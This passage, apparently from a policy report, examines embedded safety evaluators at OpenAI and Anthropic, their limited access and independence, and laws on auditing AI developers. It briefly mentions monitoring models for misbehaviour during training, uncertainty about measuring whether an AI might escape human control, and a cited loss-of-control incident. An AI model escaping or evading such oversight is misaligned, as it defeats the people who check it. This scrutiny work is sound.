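OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff do not have access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each staff member, gives them six weeks from early December, and decides whether to grant any further access they request. They can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind that Apollo Research thinks most needs outside attention, but their agreement prevents them from publishing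 the results. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see them.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they can talk to employees, but Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team skipped a test. If the records don't show it and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't publish her claim, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also prevents Apollo from publishing most of what employees know but never write down.

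Employees might not speak freely in any case. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees shortly before the agreements for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who hear about the firings may decide that talking to an evaluator isn't worth the risk.

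Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to staff OpenAI hasn't already approved.

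The other two agreements are quite different. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and correct models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the Goodfire agreement looks like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is a poor example of outside scrutiny.

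### What METR found at Anthropic

The OpenAI projects have barely begun, so the best evidence of what deep access can achieve comes from an earlier review at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

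No outsider could have reached METR's conclusion from published papers. NPR reports that the conclusion led people in the field to call for new regulation of AI that improves itself. It probably didn't cause Anthropic's six-week training delay in November, because the company had disclosed a delay in its prospectus ten days before METR published.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement is about a warning sign rather than an immediate danger, so it is only a mild test of METR's independence.

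Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, and reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but readers can't tell which one applied to a given redaction. A second evaluator or a government body could see the full evidence without publishing it, which would meet both concerns.

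### Chosen and paid by the company

The main objection to these schemes is that a company selects its own examiners and can dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that an accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people she had lived with or dated.

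Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors also makes the arrangement look better than it is. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. American law also bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave their posts, from taking jobs at banks they recently supervised. A similar rule would be useful for AI evaluators who hope to work for an AI company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes provisions on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but OpenAI can relax these rules because it wrote them.

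Some evaluators have more obvious financial conflicts of interest than others. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one fee, but it has an interest in preserving their partnership. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a laboratory should evaluate it.

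An experiment in India suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. Factories in Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists (2013) arranged for some factories to receive randomly assigned auditors instead. These auditors got a fixed fee from a central fund, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

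AI companies could pay into a similar fund and let a government or independent board assign the evaluators. In the game between two companies, an evaluator who notices half of all shortcuts and reports half of those has a 25% chance of exposing a shortcut, and a company does equally well by rushing or taking care. If she reported nine-tenths of what she noticed, the chance of exposure would rise to 45%, and taking care would clearly be better.

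The Indian experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. Also, unlike a pollution reading, an assessment of alignment has no right answer that a second evaluator can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Two honest evaluators could look at the same records and disagree. She therefore wants the evidence to be open so that other researchers can argue over it. Her advice conflicts with the redactions that companies demand, especially for the most important evidence.

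Some safeguards don't require a new fund or settled science. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Readers can then discount a reassuring report if the evaluators couldn't see the relevant records. Companies also have a reason to grant reasonable requests, because a published refusal makes them look bad.

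### Legal duties and a voluntary accord

Laws can require companies to disclose safety information. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The reporting deadline helps only if the company notices the incident and the incident meets the law's definition.

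Illinois's Senate Bill 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits, but only from 2028. At its 2025 pace, OpenAI would release about five main models between audits. An auditor could determine whether the company had followed its own procedures for each model, usually after customers had begun using it.

In September 2026 California supplemented its 2025 safety law with laws on AI auditors. Such rules matter because a company free to choose any auditor could pick one that never finds faults.

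States can also use older laws. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested these claims yet, but a judge can order a company to hand over documents that it would withhold from an invited evaluator.

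The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and examine the models, including their source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out these examinations, and a scientific panel can alert it to a model that may pose a serious risk. Academics can therefore bring concerns to a regulator that can compel a company to answer. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

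European fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. That is 500 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation. But Europe's enforcement powers are only a few months old, and an official who has to defend each demand for information will need staff who understand the answer, whom laboratories pay far more than governments do.

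The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 covers some of the same measures but does not include these powers. The companies that signed it promised internal controls, a board committee and an independent outside auditor or evaluator. They choose the evaluator themselves, and nobody can fine them for failing to appoint one. The accord does not specify who should pay, a question that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, considers the central difficulty for evaluators.

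The Accord may still have influenced what companies do. OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessments, although Altman had already promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the signing. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI mentioned the Accord but not Altman's stronger promise, and he worries that the company is retreating to the Accord's weaker commitment. A voluntary standard that every company can easily meet might give companies an excuse to do no more, but it might also get some evaluators into companies that would otherwise have admitted none.

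### Which barriers each arrangement lowers

None of the arrangements deals with all four of the main barriers. Those that give researchers computing power do little to increase disclosure, and the evaluators with the deepest access can't penalise anyone.

| Arrangement | Compute | Access | Disclosure | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint posts and leave | Yes, while at the company | Yes, for the employee | Little, because of confidentiality | None |
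| Company grants | Some | Sometimes, to models | Academics usually publish | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Some, through grants | Between members | Mostly between members | None |
| Government testing agreements | Little | Some models before release | To government, and partly to the public | None under the agreements |
| METR's Hugging Face inquiry | No | Six days, by invitation | Public report | None |
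| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | For the evaluators' tests | Wide for METR at Anthropic, narrower for the others | Public reports with redactions | None beyond publicity |
| White House Accord | No | Left to the company | Left to the company | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No | Safety plans and serious incidents | Fines up to $3 million |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | No | For auditors | Through audits | Legal duty |
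| EU powers, since August 2026 | No | On the Commission's demand | Mainly to the Commission | Fines up to 3% of turnover, and withdrawal of a model |
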